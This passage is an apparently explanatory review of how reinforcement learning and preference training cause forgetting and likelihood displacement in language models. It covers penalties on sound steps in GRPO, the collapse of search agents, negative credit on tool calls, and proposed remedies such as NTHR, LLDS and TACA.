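Suppose the model in the two-weight example has not finished learning the old task and starts at a = 0.2, where its loss on that task is 0.20. The sign of the update now determines whether it harms or helps the old task. Moving a by +0.1 raises the loss by 0.25, while moving it by −0.1 lowers the loss by 0.15. The slope contributes +0.20 or −0.20 depending on the direction, and the curvature contributes +0.05 either way.

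In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), Kwapong measured both contributions in small image classifiers. When a network had learned the first task to at least 97% accuracy, that task's remaining gradient was only 2% to 7% as large as the new task's. In the setting where forgetting was slow, curvature damage measured early in the second task predicted well which networks would forget most (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87), but slope damage was not a useful predictor. For a network that had reached only 78% on the first task, the remaining gradient was 94% as large as the new task's. Slope damage was then the better predictor (0.43, against 0.17 for curvature), though weaker than curvature had been in the slow-forgetting setting.

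Pretrained language models probably contain both kinds of skill. Watts and colleagues neglect the slope because long pretraining makes the gradient small, but this gradient is for the average loss over all the text. Suppose two equally common kinds of text have slopes of +2 and −2 for some weight. The average is zero, but moving that weight by 0.1 makes the model worse at one and better at the other. A skill that pretraining covered only briefly may also have much room to improve. Neglecting the slope is safer for a task the model has just finished learning. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) checked this assumption for a first fine-tuning task by inspecting the training losses and the sizes of the updates.

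The result also depends on how damage is measured. Some measures, such as KL divergence, track how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Such a measure is lowest, at zero, for the original model, so small steps in opposite directions increase it equally, however well or badly the model had learned the skill. However, it counts any change in the outputs as damage, even if they don't get worse.

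Both accounts are approximations for small changes. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small movement can disrupt earlier learning, but Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that these are much less of a problem near the minima of large networks. When the weights are not at a minimum, the first-order term matters most for a sufficiently small step. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses this to derive a limit on how much one update can change the probability of an old answer. Over a longer run, the quadratic approximation can break down. Kumar and colleagues calculated how far the weights could move before it became unreliable, and found that reinforcement learning passed that point within about 120 steps.

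Even an accurate local model of fine-tuning may not predict forgetting. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) describes a first-order model of how small changes to fine-tuning affect a language model's answers about facts it has already learned. The first-order model correctly predicted the effects of new changes, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data.

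### Two ideas from neuroscience

People forget gradually, even though the brain also stores many memories in shared connections. French describes an explanation by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), called complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly while the neocortex slowly extracts the structure that many experiences share. In their account, the hippocampus repeats new memories so that the neocortex can absorb them alongside older ones.

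This idea motivates replay, which mixes old examples into new training. In the second-order account, the old examples add a gradient that pulls the weights back toward the old minimum and grows as they move away from it. French describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it, as though the 8-second training had erased the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them. Similarly, in the code and mathematics experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, mixing the two subjects preserved programming skill that training on them in sequence had largely destroyed.

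The other idea is synaptic consolidation, in which connections that carry an established memory become harder to change, so new learning has to use the rest. Hinton and Plaut built an early version for neural networks in 1987. As French describes it, each connection had a fast weight that changed and decayed quickly and a slow weight that was hard to change. In the two-weight example, consolidation would hold weight a in place and leave weight b free to change. Elastic weight consolidation is based on this idea.

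Experiments on people provide some indirect support. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that learning a second movement task disrupted the first under some conditions but not others, which suggests that motor memories can consolidate. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show what changed in the synapses.

### Interference within a single task

The definition from Riemer and colleagues applies to any two examples, including two from the same task. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to interference within a task because the training data change as the agent improves. In 2020, William Fedus and colleagues found that agents playing Atari games could stop improving because learning a later part of a game damaged the behaviour they needed to reach it. In 2018, Christos Kaplanis and colleagues had reduced forgetting both within a single task and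 between tasks by using a model of synapses that change on several timescales.

In a language model, progress on one set of mathematics problems could similarly undo progress on another. GRPO provides some protection if training returns to the earlier problems. If other updates make the model occasionally fail a problem it had mastered, most of the expected correction comes from the penalty for that failure. Removing penalties could therefore make it harder for the model to keep solving such problems.

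An unrelated capability gets no such correction. If training on mathematics weakens translation, the translation errors don't affect the reward, so the damage can continue unless replay or weight protection limits it.

### Predictions for language models

For unrelated capabilities that the model has learned well, the second-order account predicts that forgetting depends on how far the weights move in directions to which those capabilities are sensitive. Movement in other directions does little damage. Removing penalties should therefore reduce forgetting only if it reduces movement in the sensitive directions, and training only on successes should cause about as much forgetting as training with penalties if that movement is equal. The damage should also accelerate when successive updates move the weights in the same direction, so measuring a single update could miss most of it.

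The sign of the advantage should matter a great deal for correct answers to the same prompt. A model that solves a problem only some of the time is not at a minimum of the loss on a correct answer, so the first-order term should dominate. A large effect on these answers would not imply similar damage to unrelated skills. Sound steps should follow the same pattern unless the model already assigns them a probability near 1, in which case they should change little.

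Researchers can separate the effects of slope and curvature by updating two copies of a model once each, rewarding an attempt in one copy and penalizing the same attempt equally in the other. They would then measure how much the loss on another task changes in each copy. For small steps, half the difference between the two changes estimates the slope effect, and half their sum estimates the curvature effect. In the two-weight example that starts at a = 0.2, the changes are +0.25 and −0.15, which gives 0.20 for the slope and 0.05 for the curvature. If the slope effect were large on unrelated tasks and consistently raised their loss when attempts were penalized, that would be strong evidence that penalizing failures erodes other capabilities.

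## Single-update measurements on correct answers to the same question

If the sign of the advantage matters most for correct answers to the same prompt, the effect should be measurable after a single update. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this one mathematics question at a time in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, and found that GRPO often barely raised the likelihood of a model's correct attempts and sometimes lowered it.

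### The precedent in preference training

Researchers first saw this problem in direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers.

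Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. Before training, a small model, OLMo-1B, gave "No" a probability of 0.85. When researchers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer "No" to "Never", that probability fell as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because these words have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

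The same thing happened when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of its own answers to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training usually penalized one refusal to favour another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar hidden states prevented the fall.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the initial supervised fine-tuning, limited model capacity and the squeezing effect. It also notes that DPO tends to weaken mathematical reasoning, where few possible answers are correct and lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

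### One question, one update

Deng and colleagues tested whether GRPO has the same problem even though it trains on fresh attempts. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on past AIME problems. Each model made eight attempts at a question, and they kept the questions with both successes and failures. They applied one GRPO update, measured its effect, and restored the original weights before the next question. For a question x with N correct attempts y_i, the measure was:

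Δ(x) = (1/N) Σ_i [log p_after(y_i | x) − log p_before(y_i | x)]

They then repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. They call it lazy likelihood displacement when a correct attempt loses probability or gains less than some small threshold.

Ordinary GRPO made correct attempts less likely on a substantial share of the DeepSeek model's questions, and barely more likely on many of the two Qwen models' questions. Without penalties for failed attempts, the gains were much larger overall, and several times as large on many of the worst-affected questions. But on some of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's questions, correct attempts ended up more likely with the penalties than without them.

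Larger gains without penalties do not necessarily mean that the model improves more. Consider the earlier group of two successes and six failures. Suppose that all eight gradients have a length of 1 and that any two have an inner product of 0.9. The first-order changes in log-likelihood, in units of the step size, are:

| | Each success | Each failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and penalties | +0.17 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
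| Rewards only | +3.29 | +3.12 | 0.17 |

Each correct attempt gains 19 times as much without penalties as with them, but incorrect attempts then gain almost as much as correct ones. Penalties widen the gap between the two more. Accuracy depends on how likely correct attempts are relative to incorrect ones, so it can improve even when correct attempts gain little. A fall in the likelihood of correct attempts is stronger evidence of interference, but it could not happen in this example because the gradients all have the same length and every pair is equally similar.

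### Failures that were nearly right

Deng and colleagues found that most of the failed attempts on the questions with the smallest gains were almost correct or in the wrong format. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to find the greatest integer n for which n² − 11n + 24 ≤ 0. It factored the expression, tested the intervals and correctly answered 8, but did not put the number in the required box.

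The worst-affected question for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B asked for 10a + b, where a and b count the intersections between pairs of graphs. In the failed attempt, the model correctly found a = 2 but took b to be 0 instead of 1, so it answered 20 instead of 21. The worst-affected question for the DeepSeek model was about the combinations of a ten-button lock. In the failed attempt, the model reached the correct answer, 770, several times but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit.

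These examples suggest that the gains were small because the penalized attempts shared most of their reasoning with the rewarded ones, though they are not a count of nearly correct failures across all the questions.

### How similarity between attempts causes the effect

Their theorem applies the gradient inner-product formula to a model's final layer. For one correct attempt, it identifies a quantity that reduces the gain in log-likelihood as it grows:

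a⁻ Σ α⁻ ⟨h, h⁻⟩ − a⁺ Σ α⁺ ⟨h, h⁺⟩

Here a⁻ and a⁺ are the sizes of the negative and positive advantages, which are 0.58 and 1.73 in the group of eight. The first sum pairs every token in the correct attempt with every token in the failed attempts. The second pairs the same tokens with every token in the correct attempts, including the attempt they come from. In each pair, the h terms are the hidden states from which the model predicted the two tokens, and α is the inner product of the two prediction errors. A prediction error is a vector whose entries are 1 − p for the token the model wrote and −p for each other token, where p is the probability the model gave that entry's token.

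Suppose a correct attempt and a failed one reach the same hidden state, where the only possible next tokens are X and Y. In the correct attempt, the next token is X.

| Probability of X | Token in the failed attempt | α | Effect of the penalty on the correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | X | +0.5 | lowers its likelihood |
| 0.5 | Y | −0.5 | raises its likelihood |
| 0.99 | X | +0.0002 | almost none |

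Penalties therefore do the most damage when a failed attempt contains the same uncertain choice as a correct one in a similar context. A penalty helps when the failed attempt contains the opposite choice, which may be why results on some questions were better with penalties.

The proof treats hidden states as free parameters, although in a real model they all depend on shared weights. It also assumes very small steps, no clipping, and attempts that all differ in their first token. The last assumption is often false, because attempts at the same problem tend to start the same way. The theorem omits two terms involving the output vectors from the full expression for the change in likelihood.

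Deng and colleagues tested the theory by ranking questions by this quantity and by measured gain, then comparing the two rankings. For the DeepSeek model, five of the ten questions with the highest predicted interference were among the ten with the smallest gains, against 1.75 expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was six of ten, against 2.1 expected by chance. The theory clearly helps predict which questions gain least, but these comparisons covered only 57 and 47 questions, respectively.

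### Removing the penalty from selected tokens

A stronger test is to intervene on the tokens that the theory identifies. Deng and colleagues gave each token in a failed attempt a score, called negative token hidden reward (NTHR), by summing α⁻⟨h, h⁻⟩ over all the tokens in the correct attempts. If a token has a high score, penalizing it should make the correct attempts less likely. In a failed attempt at counting the odd primes below 30, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all from sound parts of the reasoning.

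They set a cutoff by averaging the same kind of score over the tokens in each correct attempt and taking the lowest average. They then repeated the single-update experiment without penalizing any failed-attempt token that scored above this cutoff. As a control, they removed the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

Removing the selected penalties increased the gain for correct attempts on every question in all three models. Removing randomly chosen penalties, as a control, helped only modestly. Because the starting model, the attempts and the rewards stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that penalties on particular tokens were reducing the gain. The control is imperfect because the model will have been nearly certain of many randomly chosen tokens, and penalties on those hardly change the weights. A stricter control would remove penalties with the same total effect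 on the weights, but from tokens unrelated to the correct attempts.

The experiment also doesn't show that every high-scoring token was a sound step. The score measures a token's connection to the correct attempts, and Deng and colleagues checked only some examples for logical correctness.

### Accuracy after longer training

They next trained models for between 40 and 105 steps and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. This time they usually multiplied the penalty on high-scoring tokens by 2 × |0.5 − P|, where P is the success rate on the question, instead of always removing it. This removes the penalty when half the attempts succeed and halves it when two of eight do.

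| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 | 2.42 |

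The average improved in every row, but the gains are small and uneven. The 3B model's score on AMC, a short competition benchmark, rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, which accounts for its entire average gain. Its scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell. The result also depends on how much the penalty is weakened. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.60, below ordinary GRPO, when Deng and colleagues multiplied the penalty by P instead, and 42.66 when they multiplied it by 1 − P.

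Removing every penalty reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average by 1.3 points, from 41.14 to 39.84. Weakening the penalty on all failed tokens, rather than only the high-scoring ones, lowered it to 40.00. These differences are small too, and about half of the 1.3-point drop comes from a single problem on the 2024 AIME. Even so, these results give little support for removing penalties altogether.

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, interprets a 1.3-point drop from removing penalties as a sign that penalties help make the model more confident in correct answers. That fits poorly with the single-update results, where removing penalties usually made correct attempts more likely. A simpler explanation is that penalties help separate right attempts from wrong ones, as in the example with equally similar gradients.

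### Protecting what failures share with successes

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, developed a related remedy that uses only hidden states. For each question, they find the 64 directions in which the hidden states of correct tokens vary most, and measure how much of each failed token's hidden state lies outside those directions. The more that lies outside, the closer the penalty is to full strength.

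They compared this with an earlier method, negative sample reinforcement, which scales rewards down and so gives more weight to penalties. *ResRL* also multiplies rewards by 0.1. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | GRPO | Negative sample reinforcement | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
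| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | not reported | 64.4 | 68.3 |

The headline improvement of 9.4% for *ResRL* is the 4B model's relative gain over negative sample reinforcement, equal to 4.9 points. That model's pass@128 also rose by 7.0% across three competition benchmarks, so it became more reliable without losing rarer solutions. On the 2024 AIME, however, the 8B model scored lower with *ResRL* (50.8%) than with negative sample reinforcement (55.4%).

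These results make it more plausible that protecting shared reasoning helps, and they cover larger models than Deng and colleagues tested. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because Lin and colleagues report benchmark scores rather than changes in the likelihood of correct attempts. Their method also reduces the total penalty, and they did not test an equal reduction on random tokens.

Leaving out the prediction errors also means that *ResRL* will tend to weaken some penalties that would help the correct attempt. Where a correct attempt and a failed one diverge, the model chooses both tokens from the same hidden state, so *ResRL* tends to weaken the penalty on the wrong token even though α is negative there. NTHR can distinguish these helpful penalties from harmful ones.

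### The same question and other capabilities

In the single-update experiment, Deng and colleagues measured the likelihoods of only those correct attempts that the update had rewarded, all at the question the model had just trained on. They did not measure correct solutions that the model had not sampled, other mathematics questions, or unrelated capabilities such as translation. Their longer training runs don't test unrelated capabilities either, because all five benchmarks test mathematics.

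The mechanism gives some reason to expect less interference with unrelated text, because a translation and a failed algebra solution usually have less in common, in both their hidden states and their likely next tokens, than two attempts at the same problem. But the theorem covers only attempts at one question. It also treats hidden states as independent of one another, which leaves out the earlier layers through which training on algebra could affect translation.

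Resetting the model after each question also prevents effects from accumulating or cancelling. Over a full run, a correct method may lose more probability with each update. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) argues that this can happen in search agents.

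## Tool-using agents whose failed runs contain sound tool calls

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine and reads the results before it answers. It can write a good query, find the right page and still give a wrong answer. GRPO then penalizes the query as much as the mistake, so tool use is a good setting for testing whether penalizing failures damages skills that didn't cause them.

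### How search agents collapse

In the experiments in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Each model made five attempts per question, and each query returned three passages. The average likelihood of a 3B model's correct attempts went through three phases:

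- For roughly the first 60 steps it hardly changed, although the reward was rising.
- From about step 60 to step 120 it fell slowly. The reward kept rising and the gradients stayed about the same size, so neither revealed the problem.
- After about step 120 it fell sharply, and the gradients grew rapidly. The reward then began to fall too, and training collapsed.

Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps at both model sizes, whether or not training started from an instruction-tuned model.

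The researchers also repeated the single-update experiment from the previous section at several points during training. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update lowered the likelihood of correct attempts on more than half of the questions they tested. This is better evidence than the average over a whole run, because it compares the same attempts before and after an update. But they didn't repeat these updates without the penalties, so the measurement doesn't show whether the penalties caused the drop.

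The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. As the model becomes less confident, its failed attempts contain more unlikely tokens. Penalties affect unlikely tokens most, and where a failed attempt resembles a correct one, penalizing it also makes the correct one less likely, which lowers the model's confidence further. Search results may make this worse, because they differ from the text the model would write itself. The model's own words had lower likelihood in attempts with more rounds of search.

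Penalties cannot be the whole cause of the instability, because PPO also penalizes failures and has been more stable than GRPO in comparable search experiments. One difference is that PPO computes a separate signal for each token, so it can penalize a good query less than a bad answer. Other researchers attribute the instability to small numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the weights, but that does not obviously explain why PPO is more stable.

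### Correct searches in failed attempts

The researchers counted a failed attempt's first query as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt at the same question. The share of failed attempts with a correct first query was low early in training, reached about 50% around step 110 and was about 60% by step 140.

Over the same period, the likelihood of the model's first action fell faster than that of its second. The first action started out more likely, since the model writes it before any search results appear, but it dropped below the second around step 110. The decline accelerated after step 120.

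In one pair of attempts from step 140, a small difference in the wording of the answer determined which attempt earned the reward. The question was who won the 2015 grand final of the National Rugby League. Both attempts searched for the winner and retrieved passages from the same article. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward. The other answered "North Queensland", which did not match the reference answer, so GRPO penalized its search along with its answer. The model's language was already deteriorating by then. Before its search, the failed attempt included the sentence "Bespoken search seem to be fitting solution here which I'll commence."

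In another failed attempt from the same step, the model had to name the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*. It first wrote a long passage of unrelated words, with no valid search or answer. After an automatic message about the required format, it ran a proper search but then answered that the main character was the first-person narrator.

The timing fits the idea that penalties were making correct searches less likely, but a simple sum of rewards and penalties predicts that they would become more likely. Suppose two of five attempts succeed, and two of the three failures also begin with a correct search. Each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82, so the four correct searches receive a total of 2 × 1.22 − 2 × 0.82 = +0.82. The penalties weaken the push toward a correct search but don't reverse it. Even if all three failures began with one, the total would be zero.

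The decline must therefore come from something this count leaves out. The two rugby queries had different wording, so a reward for one did not directly cancel a penalty on the other. A penalty on one attempt can also make another with similar hidden states less likely. Deng and colleagues' theorem describes this effect, and the researchers extend it to attempts with several turns. A direct test would remove the penalty from correct first searches in failed attempts and leave everything else unchanged. The researchers did not run this test, though they suggest assigning credit to individual turns as future work.

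The likelihood can also fall without the model getting worse at searching. Many different queries retrieve the same page, and each becomes less likely when the model spreads its probability over more of them. Before the collapse, the model's entropy rose, making its wording less predictable, but the length of its attempts and the frequency of its valid searches stayed nearly constant.

### Preserving the likelihood of good attempts

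The researchers' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when training lowers the probability of attempts whose advantage is zero or more. It treats each turn separately and penalizes every drop in a token's probability, but only if the turn as a whole has become less likely since the model generated it.

Suppose a turn has three tokens whose log-probabilities change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total is −0.3, so LLDS applies a penalty proportional to the sum of the two decreases, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the middle token had instead gained 0.5, the total would be +0.1 and LLDS would apply no penalty. The model's wording of a turn can therefore change during training without penalty, as long as the original turn does not become less likely overall.

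The following table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before each run collapsed.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

With LLDS, the 3B base model still searched only once per question. When the researchers relaxed the constraint on the words of its final answer, it began to search more than twice per question, and its average rose to 44.0%.

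The comparison uses GRPO's best checkpoint, so LLDS did more than prevent the final collapse. But some of the gain probably came from longer training. In one set of runs, GRPO collapsed around step 200. A weak version of LLDS delayed the collapse only to about step 220, while a version 20 times as strong kept training stable past step 500. The GRPO scores also came from an earlier study's runs. And because LLDS limits how much training can change the model, it might stabilize training whatever caused the collapse.

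LLDS also does not directly protect sound searches in failed attempts when a group contains both successes and failures, because the failures have negative advantages. Those searches benefit only if they resemble searches in a protected attempt. The remedy is therefore stronger evidence that falling likelihoods contribute to the collapse than that penalties on sound searches cause it.

### How tool calls can receive negative credit overall

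*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a similar decline in models that write and run Python code to solve math problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 38.95% validation accuracy at training step 200, then fell to 26.64% by step 500. The same model scored 35% when trained without tools.

The model kept using Python, calling it in 67.8% of attempts during the first 200 steps and in 72.1% during the next 300. But the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. The researchers attribute this decline to the total credit that tool calls receive, which is the sum of the advantages of all the tokens in those calls.

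They used a version of GRPO that counts an attempt's reward once for every turn when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the successful attempts in a group contain M⁺ turns in total and the failed ones M⁻. The advantage is then √(M⁻/M⁺) for a success and −√(M⁺/M⁻) for a failure. If T⁺ and T⁻ are the numbers of tool-call tokens in the two sets of attempts, the total credit on tool calls is:

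T⁺√(M⁻/M⁺) − T⁻√(M⁺/M⁻) = √(M⁺M⁻) × (T⁺/M⁺ − T⁻/M⁻)

The square root on the right is always positive, so the total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed.

Suppose six of eight attempts succeed. Each successful attempt makes one tool call before answering, and each failed attempt makes two. Every call is 60 tokens long.

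| | Six successes | Two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 | 6 |
| Tool-call tokens | 360 | 240 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 30 | 40 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Total credit on tool calls | +255 | −339 |

The total is about −85, although three quarters of the attempts succeeded and all of the successes used the tool. Standard GRPO, which counts each attempt's reward once, would give −208, so the imbalance is not specific to this version of the algorithm.

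In the real training run, failed attempts contained more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones in 468 of 500 batches. The same imbalance appeared at step 300 on four sets of mathematics problems, including two where 66% and 78% of the model's training attempts were correct.

### Longer failures and repeated calls

The length of each attempt also affects the total. The training objective averaged over all tokens in a batch, so an attempt with four times as many tokens had four times the weight. In the example, suppose each success has 300 tokens and each failure has 1,200. Tool calls then make up 20% of a success and 10% of a failure. Averaged over all 4,200 tokens, the tool calls' credit is −0.02. If each attempt had equal weight, it would be +0.07.

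The researchers made the same comparison on the actual training batches, using the same attempts and advantages both times. Tool calls had negative total credit in 8.2% of the 500 batches when each attempt had equal weight, and in 80.8% when each token did. Switching from equal weight per attempt to equal weight per token turned positive credit negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and negative credit positive in only five.

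Retries help explain why failed attempts are longer and contain more calls. The model made another call on the next turn 89.4% of the time when its first call failed, compared with 11.9% when the first call ran successfully. GRPO penalizes every retry as much as the original error if the attempt eventually fails, even a retry that fixed the bug, and rewards the original error along with the retries if the attempt succeeds.

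Still, tool calls can receive negative total credit without becoming less likely. The total counts every token equally, but a penalty barely changes the probability of a token that the model is almost certain to write. In the worked example, every attempt begins with a tool call, so the model may have no serious alternative to calling the tool. The total can be negative just because failed attempts call the tool more often. In the real run, tool use rose slightly even though the total was negative in most batches.

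Weighting attempts by length is not necessarily a distortion, since it follows the basic policy gradient. Weighting them equally encourages longer failures, as in the versions of GRPO that divide by length. Changing the weighting reverses the sign of the total in 73.6% of batches, but the researchers would need to train with equal weights to find out whether the decline disappears.

### A three-part remedy

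The proposed remedy, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), makes three changes:

- If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average to zero.
- It compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. It then adjusts the advantage of the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer, in favour of whichever did better on that prompt.
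- It stores tool-calling turns from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce those calls in their original context. This is a form of replay, limited to the tokens of the call itself.

The first change only slightly reduces the penalty on a sound call in a failed attempt. In the worked example, the tool-call tokens have an average advantage of −0.14, so TACA adds 0.14 to each. This raises a call in a successful attempt from +0.71 to +0.85 and one in a failed attempt from −1.41 to −1.27, so a sound call in a failed attempt keeps 90% of its penalty. TACA brings the average across the group to zero but does not identify which calls were sound.

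Even so, it improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested:

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61% | 15.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59% | 45.97% |

The 1.5B model also improved from 41.98 to 53.70 on a set of programming tests and from 56.8% to 67.2% on a simulated shopping task.

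Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5B model's mathematics average by about 3 points: 2.97 without the credit correction, 2.66 without the comparison between tool use and direct answers, and 3.03 without replay. All three parts seem to help, but the researchers did not test replay alone, so replaying successful calls alone might provide some of the benefit attributed to better credit. They also leave variation between training runs for further study, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the parts mean little.

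The evidence that TACA keeps tool calls reliable is more limited. Over the first 100 steps of training, 86.3% of the 1.5B model's calls ran successfully with TACA, compared with 79.5% with an earlier method called ReTool. In the 3B run that prompted the study, accuracy started to fall only after step 200. Comparing the two methods over several hundred steps would better test whether TACA prevents that decline.

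### Finding the sound steps

Other methods try to identify which parts of a failed attempt were sound. Yang and colleagues ask the model to compare its failed solution with a correct reference solution, find its first mistake and propose a single corrected step. They then use supervised fine-tuning to make the correction more likely, along with the steps before the mistake, which GRPO would have penalized. Ordinary GRPO training follows.

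The fine-tuned model found at least one correct solution to 202 of 235 problems when its training examples included the steps before the mistake, and to 162 when they contained only the correction. When the examples also included the rest of the corrected solution, it solved 111. The researchers suggest that copying complete solutions reduced the variety of approaches the model tried.

The method's main drawback is that it requires a reference solution for every problem. Corrections written with a reference helped the model solve 80 of the 334 hard problems described earlier, compared with 47 for corrections written without one. Many corrections also fail. More than 4,000 hard problems yielded only 1,076 corrections that led to at least one success in 32 attempts. The method also leaves the later GRPO stage unchanged, so that stage can still penalize sound steps in new failures.

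A common alternative is a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step. It does not need a reference solution when it scores an attempt, but training it can require many sampled attempts, about three million for one series that Yang and colleagues cite. They also note that existing process reward models tend to do poorly on difficult problems.

*Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to assess failed attempts by search agents that work with both text and images. The judge compared each turn of a failed search with a successful search for the same question. It treated the successful search only as evidence of what a good investigation might involve, so the agent could take a different route. Serious mistakes received a penalty, and their later consequences received smaller penalties that faded with each turn. Turns that found useful evidence or corrected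 an earlier mistake received positive credit, but the total for each failed attempt stayed negative.

They added these elements one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter agent that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The scores are percentages on three benchmarks:

| Training | BrowseComp-VL | MM-BrowseComp | FVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 37.8 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 59.6 | 35.3 | 78.3 |
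| Credit for useful turns only | 60.4 | 36.3 | 77.7 |
| With a penalty for the first error | 61.2 | 37.8 | 80.7 |
| Full method | 63.2 | 39.5 | 83.3 |

Ordinary GRPO left the agent slightly worse than before on all three benchmarks. Giving credit for useful turns did not reliably fix this, but adding a penalty for the first error improved every score. These results suggest that penalties help when they fall on the right turn. This experiment comes closer to testing misplaced penalties than the search-agent study does, because the researchers changed how credit was distributed within failed attempts. But they measured accuracy, not how likely the agent was to produce the sound turns, and some of the differences are small.

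The method requires a successful search for every training question and a judge to read the failed attempts. He and colleagues collected the successful searches using a stronger model. The judge can make mistakes, and a turn it wrongly labels as useful will become more likely.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, avoid the judge by looking for answers that a model states partway through its reasoning. If a model reaches the correct answer to a mathematics problem and then abandons it, their method, DASH, rewards the reasoning that led to the correct answer and penalizes the reasoning that led away from it. The reasoning before the first stated answer receives a small positive advantage if the attempt reached the correct answer at some point. Otherwise it receives no update, whether or not it was sound.

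DASH needs only the final answer to each problem, but the model must state checkable answers along the way. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% for one model, from 58.90% to 60.40% for another and from 45.35% to 49.48% for a third. Removing the special treatment of reasoning before the first answer lowered the first model's average by 0.8 points, though it raised the score on one of the four benchmarks. Removing a partial reward for attempts that had reached the right answer lowered the average by 2.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from parts of the method other than sparing the early reasoning.

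Another approach needs neither a judge nor a reference solution. Xie, You and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problems and found that entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, was similar in both until the first mistake, then rose in the incorrect ones. Their method therefore reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens and concentrates it on confident ones. This reduces the penalty on much of the text after a mistake, but not necessarily on the sound steps before it, because the model may have been confident about those too.

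### Lost skills and lost habits

A model can stop using a skill without losing it. Over the first 100 steps of training with ReTool, the 1.5B model in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* used Python in 1.5% of its attempts, compared with 75.8% under TACA. Its training accuracy was about the same (49.2% against 48.1%), so it was earning the reward mostly without Python. When it did write a tool call, the call ran successfully 79.5% of the time, so it could evidently still write working code.

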